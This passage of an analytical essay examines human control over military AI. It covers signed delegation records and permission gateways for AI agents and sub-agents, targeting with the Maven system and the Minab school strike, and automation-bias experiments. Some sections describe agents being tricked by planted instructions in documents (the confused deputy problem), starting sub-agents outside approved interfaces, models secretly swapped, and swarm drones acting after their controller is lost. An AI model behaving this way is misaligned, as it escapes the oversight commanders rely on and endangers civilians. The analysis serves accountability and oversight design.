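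He proposes making systems pause before high-stakes actions and abort unless the required approval arrives in time. This suits a planned strike, where the target will often still be there in ten minutes. It would be a poor rule for C-RAM, because the rocket could land before the gun is approved to fire.

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) traces a similar loss of control through five levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, a person decides with the help of the machine's analysis. At the highest, people influence the outcome only through design and policy, and Annett and Giordano warn that it may become unclear who is responsible. They think the danger comes less from autonomy than from passive supervision. But they define meaningful involvement as the ability to "understand, allow, challenge, and/or override" what a system produces. The "and/or" weakens the definition considerably,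 since a person who could only allow the system's output would seem to satisfy it.

### Whether human organisations have the same gaps

Defenders of the existing chain reply that these problems are not unique to machines, since generals have always given orders without being able to follow how they were carried out. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes control as a series of judgements by developers, commanders and operators, none of whom has complete control. Commanders have never needed to understand the physics of a bullet, because specialists can tell them what they need to know about its risks. DiNapoli adds that a conductor can control an orchestra without playing every instrument.

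People are also less transparent than critics tend to assume. Research cited in a War on the Rocks article shows that people have little insight into how they reach decisions, although they readily offer reasons. A soldier may therefore sincerely give a wrong explanation of why he fired.

The defenders are right that the gap predates AI. The chain of command above the Marines in Beirut was formally complete, and the *McCain* had a human at every station. If many human units would fail the tracing condition, failing it can't be a reason to reject only AI. But both cases ended in disaster, and investigators treated the lack of understanding as something to correct, so the cases are poor evidence that the existing chain is good enough.

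A soldier at the bottom of the chain who is ordered to fire on a tank can see that it is actually a bus, and can refuse or ask. A conductor hears a wrong note at once. But when software carries out the last few steps, nobody at that end may be able to notice the mistake, and every copy of the software may make the same one. The Just Security article itself concludes that states must specify which people exercise judgement, and where and when they do so, which requires considerably more than a valid order.

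Jovana Davidovic, in War on the Rocks, gives an example of control in advance. The Aegis system on warships can track and engage more than a hundred targets at once, so no captain could approve every shot. Instead, the commander chooses beforehand how much autonomy Aegis will have against each kind of threat, depending on factors such as where the ship is. This can be real control, provided the commander knows what each setting does. The *McCain*'s crew, who also had a choice of settings, were steering in "backup manual" mode. That sounds like the setting with the most human control, but it removed the safeguard against transferring the steering by accident.

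## The view that each delegation must be recorded and checked by software

Once AI agents begin to delegate, an officer may read every order that passes through her headquarters and still lose track of who is acting for her, because one agent can start another and give it a task without telling anyone. Some engineers and lawyers want each delegation to be recorded, and want software to check the record before the agent acts. An agent could then launch a drone or open a file only if a chain of valid grants of authority led back to a named person.

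Memorandum 11 defines the chain of command as consisting of individuals, so nothing a program does can break it. In the engineers' version, programs are links too, and one missing or invalid link stops the action. Checkable records would also help the human chain, since they would at least provide the full list of delegations that Deeks found Congress now lacks.

### How the check works

The first record is a root grant, in which a named person who holds an authority gives part of it to someone else, with limits and an end time. A recipient who passes some of it on, to a person or a program, creates another delegation record that names the giver and the receiver, sets out the limits and points to the grant above. The giver adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If somebody later changes the limits or the end time, the signature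 no longer matches.

Between the agent and whatever it wants to use sits a gateway, a piece of software that does the following before each action:

1. It follows the records from the agent up to the root grant and checks every signature.
2. It confirms that each grant stays within the limits of the one above it.
3. It confirms that every grant in the line is still in force.
4. It compares the proposed action with the limits.
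5. It allows or blocks the action, and logs the result together with the grant that the agent relied on.

The second step applies the narrowing rule. Let P(A) be the set of all actions that A may take. If A delegates to B, then

P(B) ⊆ P(A)

This means B may do only what A may do. The same rule applies to each later delegation, so if B delegates to C, then P(C) ⊆ P(B) ⊆ P(A). However long the chain is, no program in it can hold a permission that the person at the top did not give.

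A simple way to enforce this is to let each giver add limits but never remove any. If L₁ is the set of actions that satisfy the limits from the first hand-off, L₂ the set that satisfies those from the second, and so on, then after n hand-offs the agent may take only the actions in

P(root) ∩ L₁ ∩ L₂ ∩ … ∩ Lₙ

Adding another term can shrink this set but cannot enlarge it. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a 2026 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, proposes tokens that work this way. In its example, a token gives read-only access to one project's folder on a shared drive. An agent that passes the token on can restrict it further, and the receiver cannot undo the restriction. The paper recommends giving each sub-agent only the access its task requires, so that a hacker who takes over one program at the edge of the network gains very little. It also found that the Model Context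 Protocol, a popular standard for connecting AI models to tools, had no built-in way to grant partial access.

Military doctrine has a similar rule. An admiral with operational control of a destroyer can delegate that authority or the lesser tactical control, but nothing greater. A record can also state whether the recipient may delegate at all. Admiral Felt reportedly passed his advance nuclear authority down to his own subordinates. If Eisenhower's instructions had ruled this out, a software check would have rejected the delegation. But a signature shows only whose key signed the grant. The law on subdelegation determines whether that person could pass the authority on.

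Withdrawing a grant invalidates every grant below it, because the gateway checks the whole chain of grants each time. An officer who revokes an agent's authority therefore doesn't have to find its sub-agents, or even know that they exist. Revocation removes the permission to act but doesn't halt a model that is already running.

A revocation also has to reach the gateway to take effect. If the gateway is aboard a drone that has lost its radio link, the grant stays in force until it expires. With one-hour grants, the drone can keep acting for at most an hour after the commander changes her mind. But a drone on a ten-hour patrol out of radio range needs a ten-hour grant, which she may be unable to revoke during the patrol.

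### An invented surveillance tasking

In an invented example, a combatant commander wants to find out whether a militia is moving rockets along a coastal road at night, without the militia learning that anyone is watching. The tasking passes down through five grants.

| Grant | Area | Hours | Most aircraft in the air at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatant commander to task force commander | 200 km of coast | Day and night for seven days | 12 |
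| Task force commander to operator | The northern 60 km of the coast road | 18:00 to 06:00 for three nights | 6 |
| Operator to AI agent | Kilometres 0 to 40 of that road | 20:00 to 04:00 tonight | 4 |
| AI agent to sub-agent North | Kilometres 0 to 20 | 20:00 to 04:00 tonight | 2 |
| AI agent to sub-agent South | Kilometres 20 to 40 | 22:00 to 04:00 tonight | 2 |

At 23:10 North has one drone in the air and asks to send a second one to kilometre 12. The place, the time and the number of drones are all within North's grant, and therefore within every grant above it. The gateway allows the launch, which can be traced from its log entry back to the combatant commander.

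At 23:40 South is following a truck and asks to continue to kilometre 43. The gateway blocks the request. The AI agent can't authorize it because its authority ends at kilometre 40, but the operator's authority runs to kilometre 60, so he can issue a new grant. The check has worked as intended, but the truck may be gone by the time he answers, and the commander may have wanted South to follow it.

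At 00:20 North sends a drone down to 100 metres to read the markings on another truck. The gateway allows the descent because the drone is in the permitted area at a permitted hour and only two drones are in the air. The drivers hear it and turn the convoy round, and the militia now knows that somebody is watching the road. Every grant was valid and the descent broke no limit, but it ruined the operation.

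The commander's purpose was to watch in secret, and a list of limits protects that purpose only against the failures its writers foresaw. An engineer could fairly say that somebody should have set a minimum height, and a competent staff might well have thought of it. They would also have had to anticipate the use of searchlights, landing near the road to save fuel, and flying past every half hour so regularly that the drivers could time their journeys around the flights.

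Narrowing also doesn't stop an agent from doing too little. South could keep both its drones on the ground until 04:00, and the gateway would have no action to check. In the notation above, the empty set is a subset of every P(A), so an agent with no permissions satisfies the rule. Military orders impose duties as well as grant permissions, but the narrowing rule covers only permissions.

The limit on aircraft is harder to enforce than the limits on area and hours. Suppose the AI agent had allowed each of its two sub-agents four drones. Neither grant would exceed the agent's own limit of four, but together the sub-agents could fly eight. A gateway can check areas and hours one grant at a time, but a shared quantity requires a running total across all the sub-agents.

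### Long chains and lost intent

The invented tasking reaches each sub-agent after four hand-offs. Agents that freely start other agents could produce much longer chains, and Tomašev and colleagues doubt that the person at the top could reasonably be expected to audit the program at the bottom. They use "zone of indifference", a term from the study of organisations, for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. Current AI systems have a wide zone of indifference because they generally comply unless a request triggers a safety rule. A slight misreading at one step can then pass down the chain, with each agent acting as what Tomašev and colleagues call "an unthinking router".

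Suppose each hand-off preserves the commander's intent with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The chance that the intent survives eight hand-offs is then 0.98⁸, or about 85%. If the probability for each hand-off is 0.95, the chance of surviving all eight falls to 0.95⁸, or about 66%. To preserve the intent through all eight 99% of the time, each hand-off would have to succeed about 99.87% of the time.

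Nobody measured these probabilities, and real hand-offs are not independent. An alert officer may notice and correct an earlier misreading, making the chain more reliable than the calculation suggests. Agents running on the same model may all misread an order in the same way, so a whole fleet could fail at once. Delegation records don't change the calculation in either case, because a grant can be correctly signed and properly narrow even when the agent that wrote it has misunderstood the task.

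For long chains of delegation, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" at points agreed in advance. At each one, an agent would have to either take on full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human for fresh authority.

A firm that runs an agent could promise to pay for any damage its subcontractors' agents cause, and the customer would have only one firm to deal with. This arrangement suits commerce but is much less useful to an army, because a contractor's payment might cover a wrecked aircraft but could not settle responsibility for the deaths of a family.

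Halting to ask for new authority is closer to military practice, since a lieutenant whose orders have run out asks for new ones. This works only if someone can reply. In Hepworth and colleagues' evacuation story, a vehicle that halted whenever it needed authority would have left the wounded soldier behind the fallen tree. If halts are frequent, people also start approving requests out of habit. Tomašev and colleagues suggest letting routine or predictable work proceed and requiring more of the human when the system meets something uncertain or unforeseen. That helps only if the software can detect its own uncertainty, and it would not do so if its sensor were fooled by cardboard trucks.

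*Intelligent AI Delegation* also proposes a way to supervise the lower links in a chain of delegation. If A delegates to B and B to C, B would check C's work and send A a signed report. A would not watch C directly, but would satisfy itself that B was competent to check. Military headquarters supervise each other in roughly this way, and the Marines in Beirut had several headquarters above them. A signed report makes it easy to prove afterwards that B vouched for C, but B may still have vouched carelessly. The paper reports no experiments, so how often this would happen is unknown.

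### Accountable officers and broken chains in swarms

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a more elaborate scheme, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, in *Law at the Speed of AI*, which includes a section on defence. A registry would tie every AI system to a legal person, which for a military system would be the defence organisation. The rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan would become documents that pair ordinary text with clauses software can test. A component called the legal interlock would test each act against those clauses beforehand, then allow it, deny it, forward the question to a central service or escalate it to a named person. If that person approves, the interlock would carry out only the act described in the request. For chosen types of attack, it could also require separate approvals from a commander and a legal officer.

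The scheme builds on an existing Australian rule. Australia's defence department requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for the actions and outcomes of each function that uses AI, and says that nobody can transfer this accountability to a technology. Officers must document each delegation and each transfer of accountability between officers. Blycha and colleagues would name the Accountable Officer in the record at the root. Each delegation below it would be subject to a permission ceiling, their term for the narrowing rule, so authority would shrink at each step without changing who is named at the root. A change of officer would be recorded as a signed amendment, so an investigator could see who held the post at a given time.

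One of the dangers they list is a broken chain of command in a swarm. A controlling program starts sub-agents or directs a group of drones, and one of them exceeds its authority or keeps operating after the controlling program is lost. Under the architecture, each drone would hold its own narrower credential, and the registry would list it beneath the program that created it. Its acts would remain attributable to the commander even after the drone and the controlling program were gone, so a force could not escape responsibility by using sub-agents that exist for only a few seconds.

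Recording and checking each delegation establishes who is responsible for a drone more firmly than who is directing it. If the enemy shoots down the aircraft that carries the controlling program, the other drones may still hold valid credentials for the next hour. They would keep to their area and their permitted targets, and their authority would end as specified in the mission plan. But the program coordinating them would be gone, and the commander may not know it yet because the registry would still show a complete chain.

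For operations without a radio link, Blycha and colleagues would load the clauses onto a chip in the vehicle before launch. Their example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains. The chip tests every manoeuvre and blocks any outside the plan, with or without a connection. When the link returns, the drone sends back its records and receives any revocation, which stops it from acting under the plan. A separate mandate for the whole group of agents caps their combined activity, which would cover the case of the eight drones in the invented tasking. The documents could also limit how many sub-agents an agent may create and how many generations of sub-agents may follow.

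The same design partly addresses Oktenli's worry that small steps can each be permissible but harmful together. The system could compare records from many agents and detect a combination that breaks the rules even though each step obeyed them. For most types of act, however, this comparison happens afterwards, so it would be more useful to an inquiry than for protecting the people at the coordinates.

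Blycha and colleagues acknowledge several other gaps. If software starts a sub-agent without going through the approved interface, that sub-agent receives no credential, and the permission ceiling does not bind it. Registered systems would reject it, which protects a target if the sub-agent needs their help to fire, but not if it already controls the weapon. Blycha and colleagues describe the ceiling as a design claim that still needs a formal specification and a proof. The hard part is showing that real software preserves the subset rule at every hand-off, including when two grants combine.

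There are no test results yet. Blycha and colleagues are running simulations at a supercomputing centre to compare the harm agents cause with and without the architecture, and they promise the results in a later paper. They also invite governments to discuss commercial arrangements with them, so they have a commercial interest in the results.

### Why an ordinary log is not enough

Most computer systems already log what happens, and many also trace causes, so that an engineer can see which request led to which action. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, argue that investigators generally can't work out from these records who authorised what, because the causal links between actions don't reliably show which authorisation each action falls under. One authorisation may cover a dozen actions with no causal connection to one another, such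 as searches that an agent runs in parallel. An action may also trigger another that falls under a different authorisation, as when an agent hands part of its work to a sub-agent with a grant of its own.

They give the example of an agent that reads two documents, searches a chat channel, posts a draft summary there and writes a report, all within a short time. Grouping these five actions by time gives one task, grouping them by program gives two, and grouping them by causal trace gives five. All three readings fit the log. Similarly, an agent might work for an intelligence officer and a logistics officer on the same night, and the log would show that it had looked up a warehouse but not which officer the search was for.

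The general proof is short. If a log doesn't record the authorisation behind each event, the same log is consistent with different ways of dividing the events between two authorisations, so nobody can recover the true division from the log alone. (A six-event example printed beside the proof fails because its two supposedly different divisions put the same three events under the same authorisation, but the proof doesn't depend on it.) The result is nearly true by definition, since the log omits the information needed to recover the division. The practical question is how well investigators could guess the division from the clues that remain.

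Mishra and Sharad, of the Cisco-owned software company Splunk, tested this on synthetic data with 10,000 simulated users and 100,000 agents. Only 60% to 80% of events carried a trace identifier, as happens when an organisation uses a mixture of tools. They measured what share of an authorisation's events an investigator would recover by grouping events by trace identifier.

| Type of work | Median share of events recovered from traces | Median number of disconnected pieces per authorisation |
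|---|---|---|
| Parallel searches across several tools | 6% | 35 |
| An agent that starts other agents | 100% | 1 |
| Repeated attempts after failures | 4% | 55 |

The second row is awkward for their argument, because agents that start other agents are the case most like a chain of command. Mishra and Sharad attribute the result to their simulation setup, in which all the work under one authorisation happened to form a single connected trace. That is plausible, but it means the experiment did not demonstrate the problem in the case the military would care about most. Methods that also used the timing of events had a median recovery of 100% in all three types of work. However, the measure ignores events that an investigator includes by mistake, so putting the entire log into one pile would also score 100%.

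Mishra and Sharad's remedy is a gateway that attaches an authorisation's identifier to each action as it happens, and links each sub-agent's identifier to its parent's. Its perfect score was inevitable, because it was scored against its own records. The score also counts only actions that went through the gateway, and about a fifth of those in the simulation did not. In a small trial with real software, the extra record took 247 bytes per event and usually added less than a third of a millisecond. This suggests that storage and delay would not be the main obstacle, although they expect higher figures at full scale.

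When an action arrives without an authorisation, the gateway marks it as unbound instead of leaving the field blank. Investigators can then tell whether an agent acted without authority or the record of its authorisation went missing. The gateway doesn't block the action, so an armed force would also need a check like the one in the invented tasking to stop it.

### What a valid record leaves open

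A program that nobody approved may end up using a valid grant of authority. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that someone could register an agent, build a good reputation for it and then secretly swap in a different model. They propose tying each agent's identity to a fingerprint of its model, its usual behaviour, a responsible human and a time limit. Blycha and colleagues similarly treat an unauthorised update as grounds for revocation. These measures would strengthen Directive 3000.09, which requires fresh approval when a weapon's algorithms change substantially but relies on people to notice and report the change.

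An approved program can also be tricked into misusing a valid grant, which computer scientists call the confused deputy problem. An enemy who plants false instructions in a document may get an agent to send its drones to the wrong valley, and the gateway will allow the flight if that valley is within the agent's area. Narrow grants reduce the possible damage. Afterwards, the flight would appear in the log under the officer whose authority the agent was using, but Mishra and Sharad say that their system does not determine whether anyone intended an action.

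The people who sign are another source of uncertainty. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their architecture records an officer's unthinking approval but does not prevent it. They also leave it to the commander and the legal officer to judge whether a target is military and whether the likely civilian deaths are excessive. A complete set of records could therefore lead an investigator to a signer who did not understand the system well enough to meet the tracing condition.

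Blycha and colleagues draw on a much older form of authentication. In the Chinese state of Qin, a commander held one half of a bronze tiger-shaped tally and had to match it with the ruler's half before mobilising fifty or more armoured troops, except in emergencies signalled by beacon fire. The historian Sima Qian tells of Jin Bi, a general in the neighbouring state of Wei, who received a visitor with orders to take over his army. The two halves of the tally matched, but Jin Bi doubted the order because he had 100,000 men on the frontier and his replacement had arrived in a single carriage. He was right, since the visitor had arranged the theft of the king's half. Blycha and colleagues conclude from the story that holding a credential should not be enough to confer authority, and their interlock would also test each act against the written orders. But Jin Bi became suspicious because he knew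 how a king normally replaces a general and saw that this handover was different.

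## Whether the people approving AI-supported strikes can exercise judgement

Jin Bi had the knowledge and the time to doubt a tally that matched. An officer approving targets in an air campaign may know less about each case and has to decide much faster. The US military usually responds to worries about AI in targeting by saying that a human always makes the final decision. Most critics accept this, but doubt that the decision involves much judgement when software has already found the target, ranked it and suggested a weapon.

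### What Maven prepares for the approver

The main software is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts who spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video. The early models picked out objects of interest in the footage for analysts to review. Today's system combines many data feeds on a digital map. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of a book about Maven, counts more than 179, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026).

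Every combatant command uses Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May that it had over 50,000 users, from operators in the field up to the president (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). Senior officials acknowledged that the Pentagon relied on it in the war on Iran to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

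Maven also lets far fewer people do the work. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) notes that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken about 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Most of those 2,000 presumably approved nothing, but many handled the information on its way to a commander, and any of them might have noticed something wrong with it.

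### How much time the approvers had

American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February, and more than 2,000 by 5 March. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, described this as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. Stanley put the figure at 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours in a sworn court declaration, which Schogol (2026) confirmed as authentic in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. By the time of his testimony in May, the figure was more than 13,000.

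A day has 86,400 seconds. If n people share the approval of N targets in a day and each target needs one approval, the time available for each is

t = 86,400 × n / N seconds

| Targets per day | One approver | 20 approvers in parallel | 100 approvers in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (average over the first four days) | 2 min 53 s | 58 min | 4 h 48 min |
| 1,000 (first day) | 86 s | 29 min | 2 h 24 min |
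| 5,000 (Manson's figure for what Maven can process with language models) | 17 s | 6 min | 29 min |

Whether the people approving strikes can exercise judgement depends almost entirely on how many of them there are, and the Pentagon has not published that number. Stanley's figure of 50,000 users doesn't supply it, because most of those users have no authority to approve a strike. A hundred approvers could read each file properly, but a single approver's decision would be a formality, and that person would be little more than what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who is blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over.

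The calculation also assumes that approval happens on the day of the strike. Planners usually choose fixed sites, such as air bases and radar stations, long before a war begins, and a first-day list probably consists mostly of these. An officer might have spent an hour on a file in January and used the 86 seconds only for a final check, but the file could be out of date by then. Time on the day matters more for a mobile missile launcher, which may drive away. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a commander judging an AI recommendation "on a clock that closes in ninety seconds".

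Official claims about targeting speed don't establish how long approvers had to consider each strike. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and also that synchronising targeting across Central Command's area now took hours rather than weeks. These must be different tasks, and he did not say that either was the approval itself. Central Command seems to have used much of the time saved to strike more targets, although software that gathers information faster could in principle give approvers more time to think.

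Analysts disagree about what this did to human judgement. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that human judgement remained central to targeting in Iran, and that the idea that people approved strikes in seconds is a misunderstanding. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that when people and machines work together at different speeds, the technology may end up driving the decisions, even with tight safeguards. Without knowing how many people were approving strikes, it is hard to say which account describes Iran better.

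### The strike on the school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he wasn't certain who was responsible, and later said he would accept the result of the Pentagon's investigation, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Israel said it was not involved, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

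Nearly everything else comes from unnamed American officials. In March they told reporters that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States at fault, probably because of outdated intelligence. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, planners thought the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and one official said the failures went back years and involved several layers. The Decoder reported that the military had also missed a note identifying the building as a school.

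*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) says three people later told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence, even though the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, who listed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI as contributing causes. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, names AI as the only cause, which the article does not support. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

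Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). David Petraeus, a former head of Central Command who retired from the Army in 2011, said in October that he believed a human had made the final call.

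The Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation into the school strike by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). An official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that missiles had struck the site of the school (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April. Cooper told Congress on 19 May that the full investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

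Palantir could be right that Maven worked as designed, and the officials could also be right that people relied on it too much. If CNN's sources are correct, the platform contained warnings that people disregarded, so Minab was not simply a case of people trusting a machine. On that account, somebody decided that a fresh check was not worth the delay, which was a human judgement and apparently a terrible one.

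Nobody has said publicly whether the officer who gave final approval saw the warnings or the note. An approver who saw neither would have had the authority and perhaps the time, but not the knowledge that meaningful human control requires. Some of that knowledge was in databases overseen by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is outside the operational chain of command.

Armed forces have made this kind of mistake without AI. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had given the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases meant to protect embassies still listed China's at its old address. An intelligence officer had doubted the location and called colleagues about it, but the strike went ahead. So stale data alone can explain a strike like Minab. AI may have made the Minab strike more likely by letting a smaller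 staff handle more targets, but only the unreleased findings could establish that.

The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. This check is sensible and might well have found the school at Minab. But it would also produce more warnings, and the officials there reportedly had warnings already.

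### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April, as the findings on Minab reached Central Command, the Pentagon approved a new version of *Joint Targeting*, the doctrine that all the services follow in choosing and attacking targets. It did not publish the text, but Manson disclosed it for Bloomberg on 25 June. According to Amoussou's summary of Manson's report, *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (2026), existing procedures assume that a human operator starts each action, while the new version envisages AI starting some steps by itself under human supervision. A Joint Staff representative told Bloomberg that the revision had taken several years. The Air Force has already brought updates from the joint publication into its own targeting doctrine, according to its *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026).

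The danger depends largely on which steps these are. Software that sent a drone to rephotograph a site whenever its file was more than a year old might have saved the children at Minab. It would be far more dangerous for software to add the site to a strike list without anyone asking it to.

The change also alters what happens when people are tired or busy. An inattentive officer causes a delay if a human must start each action, but if the software starts it and the officer only monitors, the action goes ahead unless somebody objects.

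A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that commanders still decide on the use of force. Cooper had written in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Vice President Vance has also said that decisions over life and death "must be made by humans and not machines", a statement Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) quoted in a letter urging Congress to put the principle into law.

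Other senior officials have been more open to change. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's AI chief, told The Washington Times (2024) that he no longer thought a human could be in the loop for every autonomous decision, though someone would always be accountable. SecurityWeek reported that Admiral Bradley, who oversees special operations forces, can imagine AI choosing targets once people are confident that it will use violence only where they intend.

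Cooper's promise is compatible with the new doctrine, because software can start many steps before the final one, and it is also compatible with Minab. Deptula, the retired general who warned about the robotics command, told Schogol that AI may support the sequence from finding a target to striking it but must not control it. That difference is much less clear in practice than on an organisation chart. Officers who accepted every recommendation would only be rubber-stamping the software's choices. Witnesses similarly warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

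### Experiments on accepting a machine's advice

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely too much on a machine. It can lead someone to follow bad advice, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no alert. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran one of the largest experiments on automation bias and aversion to AI advice in 2022, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested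 or still in testing. Participants who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most.

The same experiment was run at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They describe the results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The main comparison uses only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against the picture.

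| Result in the easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice, as a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct advice, as a share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The 3.9% figure understates how often the cadets were misled, because it counts trials in which the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. The 8.3% estimate, which adjusts for age, sex, skill at the task and views on AI, is the better guide. By either measure, the cadets were misled about half as often as the public.

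The last row probably isn't strong evidence of algorithm aversion, although Kahn and colleagues read it that way. The analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and AI advice came in about 44% of rounds, which would produce about 519 trials with AI advice. The analysis has 516. A cadet who was right, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would therefore count as having rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

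Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the source as extensively tested, while the description made little difference to the public. An army would want cadets to respond this way, provided that the description is true and relevant. It may not be relevant to errors in the data, since a targeting system can pass every test and still use a database that wrongly lists a school as a naval base.

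The cadets' advantage may come from their training, but the experiment can't prove it, because they took the test three years later than the public did, after chatbots had become common, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. More importantly, the task was easier than real targeting in two ways. Every participant gave an answer before seeing the advice, whereas Maven's recommendation may be the first thing an approver sees. Participants could also check the advice against the picture, while an officer looking at a set of coordinates labelled "naval base" may have nothing independent to compare them with.

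The design also could not measure whether people miss problems when the machine gives no alert. People who monitor actions that software has started, as under the new doctrine, would be especially prone to this kind of error. Better software may even make such errors more common. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

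Distrust of automated systems can also lead to deaths. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

An early wartime case of the same problem involved the Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both of its crew. The system's computer had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. British investigators found that its criteria for doing so were too broad for the threat in Iraq, and that the jet's identification signal had probably failed. The battery also lacked a data link to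 its headquarters, which might have given it a wider picture. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, less than the 86 seconds for a lone approver in Iran.

On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes that an officer had ordered the launchers made ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready.

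The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot batteries had worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This made sense for the heavy missile attack that the designers expected, when hesitation could be fatal, as with the rocket-defence gun. But Iraq fired few ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so a track on the screen was far more likely to be a friendly aircraft than a missile. A crew with time to reflect might have realised this. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training.

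The comparison between the Patriot crews and the cadets is worrying. The crews were trained soldiers with formal authority over the weapon, but they had been taught to trust the machine and had little to go on except the screen. Kahn and colleagues recognise this danger, and write that if an army's procedures require people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation's leaders are at fault rather than a biased operator.

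### Evidence that would settle the question

The Pentagon could answer much of this from its own records. It would have to begin with how many people approved strikes in Iran, their ranks, and what each saw on screen.

Rejection rates alone don't show whether approvers are exercising judgement. Suppose Maven recommends 1,000 targets, of which 20 are wrong, and approvers reject 20. They may have caught every mistake, or they may have rejected 20 sound targets and approved all the wrong ones. A rate close to zero could mean that the software is very accurate or that nobody is checking. Airports test baggage inspectors by adding fake images of guns to X-ray scans and counting how many the inspectors find. A military command could likewise plant false targets in exercises, including schools labelled as military sites, and measure how many its officers catch when reviewing 20 targets a day and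 when reviewing 1,000.

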